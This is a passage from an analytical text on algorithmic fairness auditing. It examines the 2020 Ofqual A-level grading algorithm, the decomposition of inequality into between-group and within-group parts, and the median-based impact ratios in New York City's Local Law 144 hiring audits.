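Ofqual also checked for bias by comparing results with those of earlier years for groups defined by sex, ethnicity, deprivation and other attributes. The check covered 30 subjects, not including mathematics, and used Ofqual's scale from 0 to 6.

| | Mean grade, 2019 | Mean grade, 2020 | Standard deviation, 2019 | Standard deviation, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
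| Female students | 3.57 | 3.63 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Male students | 3.42 | 3.43 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| White students | 3.53 | 3.58 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| Black students | 3.18 | 3.23 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Least deprived third | 3.64 | 3.67 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Most deprived third | 3.31 | 3.38 | 1.38 | 1.36 |

The changes were small, and Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. The small changes were useful evidence that the algorithm and the teachers' rankings hadn't lowered a whole group's results. But an algorithm designed to reproduce each school's past results will also tend to reproduce the national average and spread of grades for large groups. It can do this while giving many students the wrong grade, as long as the grades they should have had go to others in the same group.

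To find such errors, Ofqual would have needed to know what each student would have got in an exam. The closest available substitute was the teacher's grade, which was often too high.

### How many grades the algorithm lowered

| Final grade compared with the teacher's grade | Share of 718,276 A-level results |
|---|---|
| Higher | 2.2% |
| The same | 58.7% |
| One grade lower | 35.6% |
| Two grades lower | 3.3% |
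| Three or more grades lower | 0.2% |

The executive summary emphasised that 96.4% of grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. That figure is correct, but it includes the more than a third of all results that the algorithm lowered by one grade. One grade can decide whether a student gets into university or passes at all. *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a later Ofqual study by Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, found that 28% of results that teachers had graded E became fails.

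Most students take several A levels, so small reductions could add up. Noden and colleagues found that 68% of students had at least one result below the teacher's grade and that 10.3% lost three or more grades in total. Over 40% of that second group lost one grade in each of three subjects. A table of individual results doesn't show this tail, because it records each of those students as three separate one-grade reductions.

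### Who lost the most grades

To compare students on equal terms, Noden and colleagues looked at those who took three A levels, all in classes too large for special treatment. The share who lost three or more grades varied by group:

| | Lost three or more grades |
|---|---|
| White students | 12.1% |
| Asian students | 15.0% |
| Black students | 15.9% |
| Least deprived fifth | 11.3% |
| Most deprived fifth | 15.3% |

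These gaps are larger than the average grades would lead one to expect, although all the groups overlap heavily. Most of them shrink or disappear when the analysis compares students at the same school. Black students' odds of losing three or more grades were 20% higher than White students' before this adjustment and 4% higher after it, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Differences between schools accounted for about 30% of the variation, while students' sex, ethnicity, deprivation and other recorded characteristics accounted for about 1%.

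Noden and colleagues conclude that the algorithm did not systematically and substantially disadvantage particular groups. That is reasonable if the question is whether the algorithm treated classmates differently. But the algorithm graded students partly on their school's record, and adjusting for school removes any disadvantage that students suffered because of their school. If Black students more often attended schools where the algorithm lowered many grades, more of them still lost three grades.

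Students with the best GCSE results were less likely to lose three grades, and Noden and colleagues suggest this was partly because grades have a ceiling. A teacher can't give a student who deserves an A* anything higher, so the algorithm has no overgenerous grade to lower. Similarly, *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* attributes the larger rise in average grades at previously lower-performing schools to those schools having more room to improve.

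### The withdrawal

Students received the algorithm's grades on 13 August 2020. Four days later, after many had complained, Ofqual abandoned those grades. *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* acknowledged the students' distress and said that grades would now follow teachers' submissions. Under the rule in *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification*, A-level students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the algorithm's.

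This reversed every reduction, large or small, but it also caused the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent. It did not help students whose teachers had underestimated them, unless the algorithm had raised their grade.

### Harm in the tail or a difference in averages?

For every 100 results, the algorithm took away about 43 grades in total. About 36 of those came from results it lowered by a single grade, so most of the reduction was outside the tail. The average change was −0.4 of a grade, and the skewness was about −0.65, much milder than in the ten-student example. Much of the reduction was probably a justified correction, since even the algorithm's results were better than those of 2019.

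The advantage of independent schools was a difference in averages. An auditor could have found it by comparing averages by type of school as well as by sex, ethnicity and deprivation, without measuring skew.

There was also a tail of students, one in ten, who lost three or more grades in total. The method was bound to misjudge some students who were much better than their school's record suggested, and comparing the average grades of demographic groups could not reveal them. But nobody knows how many of the students who lost three or more grades would have earned higher grades in an exam, so the data don't show how many of these large reductions were mistakes.

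## Whether inequality inside a group is itself unfair

Suppose the A-level algorithm had taken deserved grades away from one student in twenty in every ethnic group. A comparison of group averages would have found nothing wrong, but those students would still have had a good complaint. The argument for taking it seriously runs as follows:

1. Institutions owe fairness to individual people.
2. Two groups can have the same average outcome even though the system treats some members far worse than others like them.
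3. Equal averages therefore don't show that the system treats people fairly.

Most people accept that institutions owe fairness to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) notes that egalitarian theories tend to start from the idea that all people have the same fundamental worth.

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, repeat a well-known example in which a selector gives two groups equal selection rates by choosing the qualified members of one and the unqualified members of the other. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) reports a more general objection to group criteria, that a developer can satisfy any of them by changing who gets the good decisions, without treating anybody more fairly.

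Equal group averages don't prove fairness, but it doesn't follow that unequal outcomes within a group are unfair. To establish unfairness, an auditor must also show that the people with different outcomes were alike in the ways that matter.

### Merit and need

People in the same group who get different outcomes often differ in relevant ways. The students in group B who scored 22 and 74 may have written very different exam scripts, and a hospital that gave every patient the same treatment would serve them badly. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) includes such differences in its definitions through a variable, J, which stands for whatever justifies unequal treatment in a given setting, such as need in the case of welfare payments or excellence in the case of a prize. People who differ in J can deserve different outcomes. Two innocent defendants have the same J, so they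 deserve the same verdict.

This objection rules out judging fairness from the spread of marks alone. People can still complain about the spread of errors, because nobody deserves to have their exam marked wrongly.

Someone still has to decide what counts as merit. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises a warning from Kasy and Abebe that an algorithm can reinforce existing inequality if it is fair only among people the decision-maker considers equally deserving. For instance, a lender may treat applicants alike if they are equally likely to repay, and still refuse most people who grew up poor.

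### What discrimination law protects

Another objection is that fairness audits exist to find discrimination, and discrimination concerns groups. An examiner who marks carelessly treats some students unfairly, but not because of their sex or ethnicity.

U.S. courts have had to decide how far a good result for a group excuses unfairness to its members. In the Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for supervisor posts to pass a written exam. 54% of the 48 Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the 259 White candidates. The agency later promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the White ones, and argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

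The Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII mainly protects the individual employee, so the agency could not excuse a discriminatory exam by pointing to its generous treatment of other Black candidates. It had to show that the exam measured skills the job required. Justice Powell replied in dissent that the plaintiffs had used group figures to prove their case, so the agency should be free to use them in its defense.

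*Teal* supports the argument less than it first seems to. The plaintiffs won because pass rates on the exam differed by race. If the rates had been equal, a Black candidate who failed through careless marking would have had no claim of this kind. According to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court more recently held unanimously that plaintiffs from majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of evidence. In a passage quoted by CUPA-HR, an association of university personnel staff, the Court wrote that the law "focuses on individuals rather than groups". But the same limit applies here, because an individual still has to show discrimination based on a protected characteristic.

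Inequality within a group often falls outside discrimination law, but it can still be unfair. A university has reason to care about careless marking whether or not anyone can sue. An auditor should report inequality within groups separately from discrimination, so that nobody mistakes one for the other.

### An index with two parts

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, proposed a way to measure both at once. They first give each person a **benefit**:

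b = prediction − truth + 1

For a loan, the prediction is 1 if the lender approves the applicant and 0 if not, and the truth is 1 if the applicant would repay.

| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1 | 2 |
| Rejected | 0 | 1 |

People who get what they deserve have a benefit of 1. Those who get a loan they don't deserve have a benefit of 2, and those who are denied a loan they do deserve have a benefit of 0.

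Speicher and colleagues then measure how unequal the benefits are with the **generalised entropy index**, which economists use for incomes. For n people with an average benefit of μ, it is

GE(α) = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

The auditor chooses α, which can be any number except 0 and 1 in this formula. Speicher and colleagues use 2 in their experiments, which makes the index half the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean.

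The index is 0 if everyone has the same benefit. Moving some benefit from a person with more to a person with less lowers the index, as long as the first person doesn't end up with less than the second. Doubling everyone's benefit or adding an exact copy of the whole population doesn't change it.

Unlike the Gini coefficient, the index also splits exactly into two parts. If group g has n_g members and an average benefit of μ_g, then

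between groups = 1/(α(α − 1)) × Σ (n_g/n) [(μ_g/μ)^α − 1]

within groups = Σ (n_g/n) (μ_g/μ)^α × GE(α) of group g

The between-group part is what the index would be if every person had their group's average benefit. To get the within-group part, the auditor calculates the index for each group and adds the results, giving more weight to groups that are large or have a high average benefit.

### Ten loan applicants

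Speicher and colleagues illustrate the index with ten applicants in three groups and two classifiers, C1 and C2. Half the applicants deserve approval, and each classifier approves five.

| Group | Deserve approval | C1 benefits | C1 mean | C2 benefits | C2 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1.25 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1 |

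The overall mean is 1 for both classifiers, so with α = 2 the index is the sum of the squared benefits, minus 10, divided by 20. C1's squared benefits add up to 14, and its index is 4/20 = 0.2. Replacing each benefit with the group mean gives the between-group part:

(2 × 1² + 4 × 1.25² + 4 × 0.75² − 10)/20 = 0.025

The other 0.175 is within groups, with 0.1375 from group 2 and 0.0375 from group 3.

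C2's squared benefits add up to 16, so its index is 0.3. Its three group means are equal, so all of that inequality is within groups. C2 approves as many people in each group as deserve it, but one approval in each group goes to the wrong person. An auditor who compared average benefits would find C2 perfectly fair and C1 slightly unfair, although C2 makes six mistakes and C1 makes four.

An audit of selection rates would also find a difference, but in C1's favour. C1 approves half of every group, while C2 approves half of group 1, a quarter of group 2 and three-quarters of group 3.

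When undeserved approvals and undeserved rejections are equally common, as here, the index with α = 2 is half the error rate. The total then adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy, so only its split into inequality between groups and within groups is useful.

### The choice of benefit

The results depend heavily on what counts as a benefit. An auditor could ignore what people deserve and score everybody with a loan as 1 and everybody without one as 0. The table compares the two choices for the same ten applicants.

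| | Mistakes | Index of benefits relative to what people deserve | Index of raw approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C2 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Approve everyone | 5 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Reject everyone | 5 | 0.5 | Undefined |

On the index of raw approvals, a lender that makes no mistakes scores no better than C2, which makes six. This is a numerical example of the merit objection, and measuring benefits against what people deserve resolves it.

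But both indices are low for a lender that approves everyone. Speicher and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which few applicants would repay and the lender can't tell which. If 10% would repay, approving everyone is right only 10% of the time but has an index of 0.012, lower than the 0.056 for rejecting everyone, which is right 90% of the time. This happens because undeserved loans raise the average benefit, and the index measures inequality relative to that average.

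It is doubtful whether an undeserved loan benefits the borrower, who may default. Speicher and colleagues let auditors choose other benefit values, and the choice can do harm. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that a regulator who imposes a fairness rule based on a mistaken idea of what people gain from decisions can leave the disadvantaged group worse off than it would be with no rule.

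Dividing by the average also has the awkward effect that the same gap can get a different score depending on which group has the higher error rate. Speicher and colleagues consider two groups that make up 70% and 30% of the people who should get a negative decision, such as people whom fraud software should not flag. To measure false positive rates, they give a benefit of 1 for each correct decision and 0 for each mistake. If the error rate is 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, the between-group part of the index is 0.06. If the rates are swapped, so that the minority has the higher error rate, it falls to 0.04, although the gap is still 20 points.

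For exam marks, the constant in the benefit formula must be larger than 1, because benefits can't be negative. If errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 marks, the index is 0.045 with a constant of 10 and 0.00045 with a constant of 100. With α = 2, the index is the same for the two groups of ten students whose errors differed only in skew. A lower α gives more weight to people with the smallest benefits.

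### How much of the unfairness lies between groups

Speicher and colleagues tried the index on two datasets that fairness researchers often use. The Adult data, with 44,434 people after filtering, records whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS data covers 5,786 criminal defendants and whether they reoffended within two years. For each dataset, they trained three standard kinds of model and averaged the results over ten random splits into training and test data.

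For one COMPAS model, the index reached about 0.6 as the share of people who got the favourable prediction varied, but its between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. The paper concludes that methods for closing gaps between groups may address only a small fraction of a system's unfairness.

That conclusion needs care, because the between-group part of the index can be small even when the gap is serious. Suppose two equally large groups have average benefits of 0.9 and 1.1. In the first group, undeserved rejections outnumber undeserved approvals by 10 per 100 people, and in the second, undeserved approvals outnumber undeserved rejections by the same amount. Most auditors would call that a large gap, but it adds only 0.005 to the index. If a third of all predictions are wrong, which is about the error rate of the COMPAS models, the whole index is around 0.17. The between-group share is then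 only about 3%, even though there may be substantial discrimination.

The share also depends on how finely the auditor divides people. It grew when Speicher and colleagues combined sex with race and age, and it would reach 100% if each person were a group of one.

### When closing a gap makes things worse inside a group

Speicher and colleagues then tested what happens to the within-group part when a developer tries to remove a gap between groups. They used a method by Zafar and colleagues to train a series of models on the COMPAS data, with an increasingly tight limit on the difference in false negative rates between White and non-White defendants. A false negative here is a defendant whom the model wrongly expects to reoffend.

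As the limit was tightened and the between-group part fell, inequality among White defendants rose almost continuously. Overall unfairness by this measure also rose over part of the range, and at some settings it was higher than for the model without any fairness constraint. This was one method on one dataset, so it shows that the trade-off can happen, but not how often it does.

They also compare two models among those that meet a given accuracy requirement, one with the lowest overall unfairness and one with the lowest between-group unfairness. They prove that if the two differ in between-group unfairness, the second has more unfairness both within groups and overall. But a developer may not have the first model. Compared with an ordinary model, a fairness constraint can still reduce both within-group and overall unfairness.

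Newer evidence is mixed. Dentcheva and Tian compared several methods on the Adult data and on census data about public health insurance. Every method that directly limited the gap between groups raised within-group inequality slightly, while their own method lowered it. *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) limits the inequality index during training while minimising errors.

### Who changes places

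A fairness method can also change the order of people within a group. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, compared the scores of an ordinary neural network with its scores after applying seven fairness methods to five datasets. In one dataset, the network predicts which of 649 students at two Portuguese schools will do better than average in mathematics. From the rank correlations, one can estimate how often two students of the same sex changed places:

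| Fairness method | Pairs of boys who swapped order | Pairs of girls who swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate Impact Remover | 5% | 5% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 8% | 10% |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 13% | 16% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 38% | 39% |

If the order were random, half of all pairs would swap. The other three methods keep the original scores and change only the decisions, but one of them changes the decisions of people chosen at random.

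In an extreme case on the Adult data, Learning Fair Representations selected women and men at rates only half a percentage point apart, a gap most audits would pass. But within each sex, it ranked high earners above low earners barely more often than chance, and it selected only 0.5% of people when 24% had high incomes.

Reordering people within a group isn't always bad. Goethals and colleagues prove that it makes sense only if the data are biased within a group as well as between groups. Suppose women earn 10% less than men at every level of education because of discrimination. Women are still in the right order in the data, and a lower cutoff for them is enough to correct the bias. But if employers underpay mothers in particular, the order among women is wrong. On the Adult data, Adversarial Debiasing made the ranking slightly more accurate for both sexes. Retraining a network without any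 fairness method would also change some people's ranks by chance, so these figures probably overstate the effect of the methods.

Quotas can have a similar effect. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (2019) describes a selector who needs a certain number of young people and a certain number of American Indians. The way to meet both quotas with the least loss in total score may be to choose a young American Indian who is not among the top scorers in either group, ahead of higher-scoring members of each.

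### Equality by making some people worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1997) uses "Principle of Equality" for the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. In *Equality or priority*, Parfit (1991) raises the **levelling-down objection** to this view, which is that it implies that making the better-off worse off would be an improvement in one respect even if it helped nobody. Most people find this hard to accept. Some egalitarians, including Temkin, accept it, but they need not think the change is better overall.

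Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness software often levels down. They imagine a system that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among White ones. The developers can make it flag more Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Eventually there are too many false alarms to go further, and a gap remains. The developers could close it by levelling down, which here means flagging fewer White patients, but this would miss more cancers without helping any Black patient.

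Developers may do this unintentionally. They usually aim to equalise a rate while losing as little accuracy as possible, and they lose the least by changing the least certain predictions in both groups. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, the software closed the gaps partly by raising the rate for one group and partly by lowering it for the other.

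The levelling-down objection applies when one group's loss helps nobody in the other. It doesn't apply when a college with a fixed number of places admits fewer men so that it can admit more women. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) shows that some changes that bring a classifier closer to a fairness criterion can leave every group worse off.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose **minimum rate constraints**. The developer sets a minimum, such as detecting at least 85% of cancers in every group, and doesn't penalise a group for exceeding it. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a model of acceptance decisions. Giving more weight to equality between groups can lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, but no group's rate falls under a rule based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off.

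### Priority to the worst-off, tail risk and like cases

An inequality index has the same weakness, because it doesn't measure how well off people are. Two of the researchers who proposed using such indices to measure algorithmic unfairness made this point themselves in another paper the same year. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, compare models that give different benefits to five people. Three of their models show how the rival principles differ:

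| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0.8 for everyone | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Inequality index (lower is fairer) | 0 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| Average square root | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| Worst-off person | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Average of the two worst-off | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same average, but Model 1 does better on every other measure. Under Model 3, four people gain and the fifth loses 0.02. Model 1 still does better on the index and the worst-off person's benefit, but Model 3 does better on the other measures.

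The square root expresses what Parfit calls the **Priority View**, that a gain matters more the worse off the person is. Raising someone from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.067 to the sum of square roots, while raising someone from 1.1 to 1.2 adds 0.047. Heidari and colleagues justify such measures with a thought experiment from Rawls, in which people choose a system without knowing which person they will be, so someone who dislikes risk would give extra weight to the low benefits. As the formula is made more extreme, the result eventually depends only on the worst-off person.

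In practice the index and the priority measure may rarely conflict. Heidari and colleagues show that a priority measure and the matching inequality index always agree when average benefits are equal. The two measures also ranked five models on the COMPAS data in the same order, even though the models' average benefits ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. But priority measures have a worse version of the approve-everyone problem, since every extra approval raises the total. Heidari and colleagues therefore set a minimum value for the priority measure and choose the most accurate model that meets it.

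**Tail-risk measures** lie between the average and the worst case. They come from finance, where an investor might look at the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The last row of the table gives the equivalent average for the worst-off 40%. Dentcheva and Tian use this approach to train classifiers. They calculate a risk for each group that gives extra weight to large errors, then add a penalty if the groups' risks differ. Such a measure weights people by rank, whatever their actual level of benefit. This is closer to the view Buchak defends in *Relative Priority*, that a person's good counts for more because others are better off, even though inequality itself isn't bad.

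Minimum rate constraints reflect a fourth idea, that what matters is whether everyone has enough. Models 1 and 3 are both acceptable with a minimum benefit of 0.75, but only Model 1 is with a minimum of 0.79. Which models pass therefore depends on the minimum, which someone has to choose and defend.

O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that choosing among these principles requires a reason for objecting to inequality. Gaps between groups matter most if the worry is that a group will suffer stigma, while the tail matters most if the worry is that a few people, whatever their group, will lose their homes. Liang and Lu (2024) conclude in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* that statistical comparisons of groups and choices made behind Rawls's veil of ignorance are fundamentally different approaches, so an auditor can't assume that satisfying one will satisfy the other.

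An older principle is to treat like cases alike. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues made it precise in 2012 by requiring that the difference between two people's chances of a good decision be no larger than the difference between the people. This rules out arbitrary treatment within a group, but someone has to define how similar any two people are. Speicher and colleagues add that a system can meet this requirement by giving everyone the same decision, or even by reversing every decision of a fair system.

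Treating like cases alike can also leave people with unequal outcomes. If two equally good candidates apply for one job and the employer tosses a coin, the winner gets a benefit of 1 and the loser gets 0. The generalised entropy index would be the same if the employer had hired a friend's daughter, so an auditor would need to know how the employer made the choice.

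## New York City's hiring audits: from average scores to the median

Under Local Law 144, which the New York City Council passed in 2021, an employer can't use an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. *Artificially Inevitable* (New York City Public Advocate, 2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States.

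The law left the calculations to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The department first told auditors to compare average scores, then replaced the averages with a comparison at the median.

### The draft, the comments and the final rule

DCWP published its first draft of the rules in September 2022. For tools that select or reject people, the draft required auditors to compare selection rates, and later versions kept this requirement. For tools that give scores, the draft defined the impact ratio as "the average score of all individuals in a category" divided by the average score in the highest-scoring category, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2022) reported.

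Holistic AI, a London firm that audits such tools, objected in a comment to DCWP that October that "the mean score will not be informative" if there are outliers or if scores are bimodal, meaning that they form two clusters with few people in between. The firm suggested looking at the distribution instead. The New York Civil Liberties Union raised the related problem that a tool may show a disparity at one cutoff but not at another. It wanted employers to disclose any difference between the cutoff in the audit and the one they used.

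A second draft in December 2022 replaced the mean with the median. Holistic AI commented again in January, warning that bimodal scores could make the median misleading too, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). The department kept the median, and the rule took effect on 5 July 2023.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* attributes the second draft to "various issues raised in the comments" and lists the new calculation among the changes. It doesn't explain why the department chose the median.

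Under the final rule, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants together. A group's **scoring rate** is the share of its members who "receive a score above the sample's median score". The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the highest-scoring group. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Hispanic women, but may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

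### What the change achieved

The twenty exam marks from the start show how the two versions differ. The median of all twenty is 61.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft rule: mean mark | 60 | 60 | 1.00 for both |
| Final rule: marks above 61 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.50 for group A |

The final rule shows a large difference that the draft rule did not. But it makes group B look favoured. It also doesn't show that the student with 22 marks is in group B, because everyone at or below the median counts the same.

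The result also depends on whether the auditor counts marks equal to the median. Two students in group A got exactly 61. If the auditor counted marks at or above the median, the shares would be 5 of 10 and 6 of 10, and the ratio would rise to 0.83. Ties are common when a tool gives coarse scores, such as one to five stars. If more than half the applicants get five stars, the median is five stars, nobody scores above it and the ratio is undefined.

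For ordinary gaps between averages, the final rule is much stricter than the draft. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 10, and the higher group averages 50. The ratio would fall below 0.8 under the draft only if the other group averaged less than 40, one standard deviation lower, but under the final rule it would do so at any average below about 47.

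A ratio of averages also depends on where the scale starts. If two groups average 40 and 50, the ratio is 0.80. If the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio becomes 140/150, or 0.93, although every applicant keeps the same rank and the share of each group above the median doesn't change.

The final rule's weakness is that it checks only one cutoff, which half of all applicants pass. Employers are often far more selective. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, or about 29 for each. A screening tool would probably pass more than one applicant in 29, since some people fail at interview, but it might well pass far fewer than half.

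The cutoff matters even when groups differ only in their averages. In the example above, a group that averages 47.2 has a ratio of 0.80 at the median, but 0.56 if the employer interviews the top 5% of applicants.

### The impact ratio at every cutoff

Holistic AI's staff developed the firm's objection into a paper, *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023). They call the draft rule's measure MeanDI and the final rule's MedDI, where DI stands for disparate impact. They propose plotting the impact ratio at every possible cutoff.

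Let p be the share of all applicants whom the employer rejects, and Q(p) the score that separates them from the rest. The impact ratio for group i is then

Rᵢ(p) = share of group i scoring at least Q(p) ÷ the highest such share in any group

If all the groups have the same distribution of scores, Rᵢ(p) equals 1 at every p for every group. MedDI is the value of Rᵢ(p) at p = 0.5, except that Filippi and colleagues count people who score exactly the median.

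Two further measures reduce the whole curve to one number per group. **AucDI** is the average height of the curve, and **PfDI** is the share of cutoffs at which the group passes the four-fifths rule:

AucDIᵢ = ∫₀¹ Rᵢ(p) π(p) dp

PfDIᵢ = ∫₀¹ 1[Rᵢ(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp

The term in square brackets is 1 when the ratio is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The auditor can use the weights π(p), which add up to 1, to give more importance to likelier cutoffs. Filippi and colleagues weight all rejection rates equally in their experiments and treat a value below 0.8 on either measure as a sign of bias.

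The first example compares two normal distributions with equal means and unequal spread, and both of the city's measures, MeanDI and MedDI, equal 1. In the second, one group's scores cluster around 50, while the other group's scores are bimodal, with equal clusters around 20 and 80. Both groups have a mean and a median of 50, so both measures are again exactly 1.

A simplified version shows what happens at other cutoffs. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the clusters don't overlap.

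| Number selected out of 200 | From the middle group | From the two-cluster group | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 75 | 25 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The city's rule uses only the row for 100, where the two groups happen to be equal, but an employer who takes the best 50 people takes nobody from the middle group. With equal weights, AucDI is 0.63 for the middle group and 0.86 for the two-cluster group, while PfDI is 0.55 and 0.66. PfDI therefore correctly flags a problem for both groups, since each does badly at some cutoffs.

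In a third example, both groups have two clusters of scores. The lower cluster is around 30 in both groups, but the upper one is around 70 in the first group and 80 in the second. The groups do equally well until the cutoff passes 50, and then the first group falls behind. The ratio at the median is close to 1, and the ratio of means is 0.91.

Equal weights can hide a disparity too. Suppose two equally large groups have identical scores except in their top fifths, where every member of the first group outranks every member of the second. The second group then has an AucDI of 0.85 and a PfDI of 0.82, which both pass. But an employer who interviews the best tenth of applicants would interview nobody from that group. If the auditor instead put all the weight on cutoffs that select a tenth of applicants or fewer, both measures would be 0. Filippi and colleagues recognise that good weights would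 greatly improve the measures, but to choose them the auditor needs to know roughly how selective employers are.

### Ten models and 77,460 candidates

Filippi and colleagues also had data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and passed those who scored at least 50. For each model, they compared the impact ratio at that cutoff with the ratio at the median, once for sex and once for ethnicity. The resulting 20 comparisons covered 77,460 candidates.

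They expected little difference, because a cutoff in the middle of the scale should be near the median if scores are symmetrical. In four of the 20 comparisons, though, one ratio was below 0.8 for some group and the other was not:

| Model and group | Means | Median | Company's cutoff | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.50 |
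| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.65 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.66 |

In Model 3, the clearest case, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.89 by means and 0.85 at the median, but only 0.75 at the cutoff the company used. An audit under either version of the city's scoring rule would have found this group's ratio to be above four-fifths.

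The first two cases are weaker evidence. Both ratios at the median are so close to 0.8 that a few candidates could have changed the result. For Model 2, the median was also the stricter measure, since Asian candidates did much better at the company's cutoff.

The table doesn't clearly support the two new measures either. AucDI is above 0.8 for Models 3 and 5, so it misses the same two disparities that the median missed by a wide margin. PfDI flags all four cases, including Model 2, where the ratio at the company's cutoff was 0.91. Filippi and colleagues note that PfDI flags more often than the other measures, and recommend that auditors compute several measures. They also say that if an employer has a known cutoff, an auditor should treat the tool as making yes/no decisions and compare selection rates at that cutoff.

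These results come from one company, and the researchers worked for a firm that sells audits, so they had a commercial interest in more thorough ones. Data from other employers would therefore be useful. These limitations don't affect the bimodal example, which anyone can check with arithmetic.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public list and employers put the audits in different parts of their websites. Gerchick and one other team member worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for stricter auditing.

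The collection covers only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that Cornell researchers had earlier found audits from 18 of 391 employers. Missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that description.

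Gerchick and colleagues call the sample median an "unrealistic" choice because employers set their own thresholds, which vary widely. They recommend that auditors also measure disparities "at all points in the distribution of applicant scores", and suggest that the law could make employers' thresholds public. The first recommendation is practical, since some published reports already give results for the same tool at several cutoffs.

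Pooled data make the mismatch worse. The rule lets an auditor combine records from several employers and many kinds of job. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. An employer that interviews one applicant in 20 and another that interviews half can therefore post the same figures. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that contained many identical numbers, probably because the reports drew on the same analyses.

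Pooling can also hide a disparity in one type of job. Parity, another auditing company, had warned DCWP about a tool that is fair to nurses but unfair to engineers. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for nursing jobs, and half of each group scores above the median. Another 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and 65 of the men and 35 of the women score above it. The ratio is 0.54 for engineers but 0.89 for all applicants pooled.

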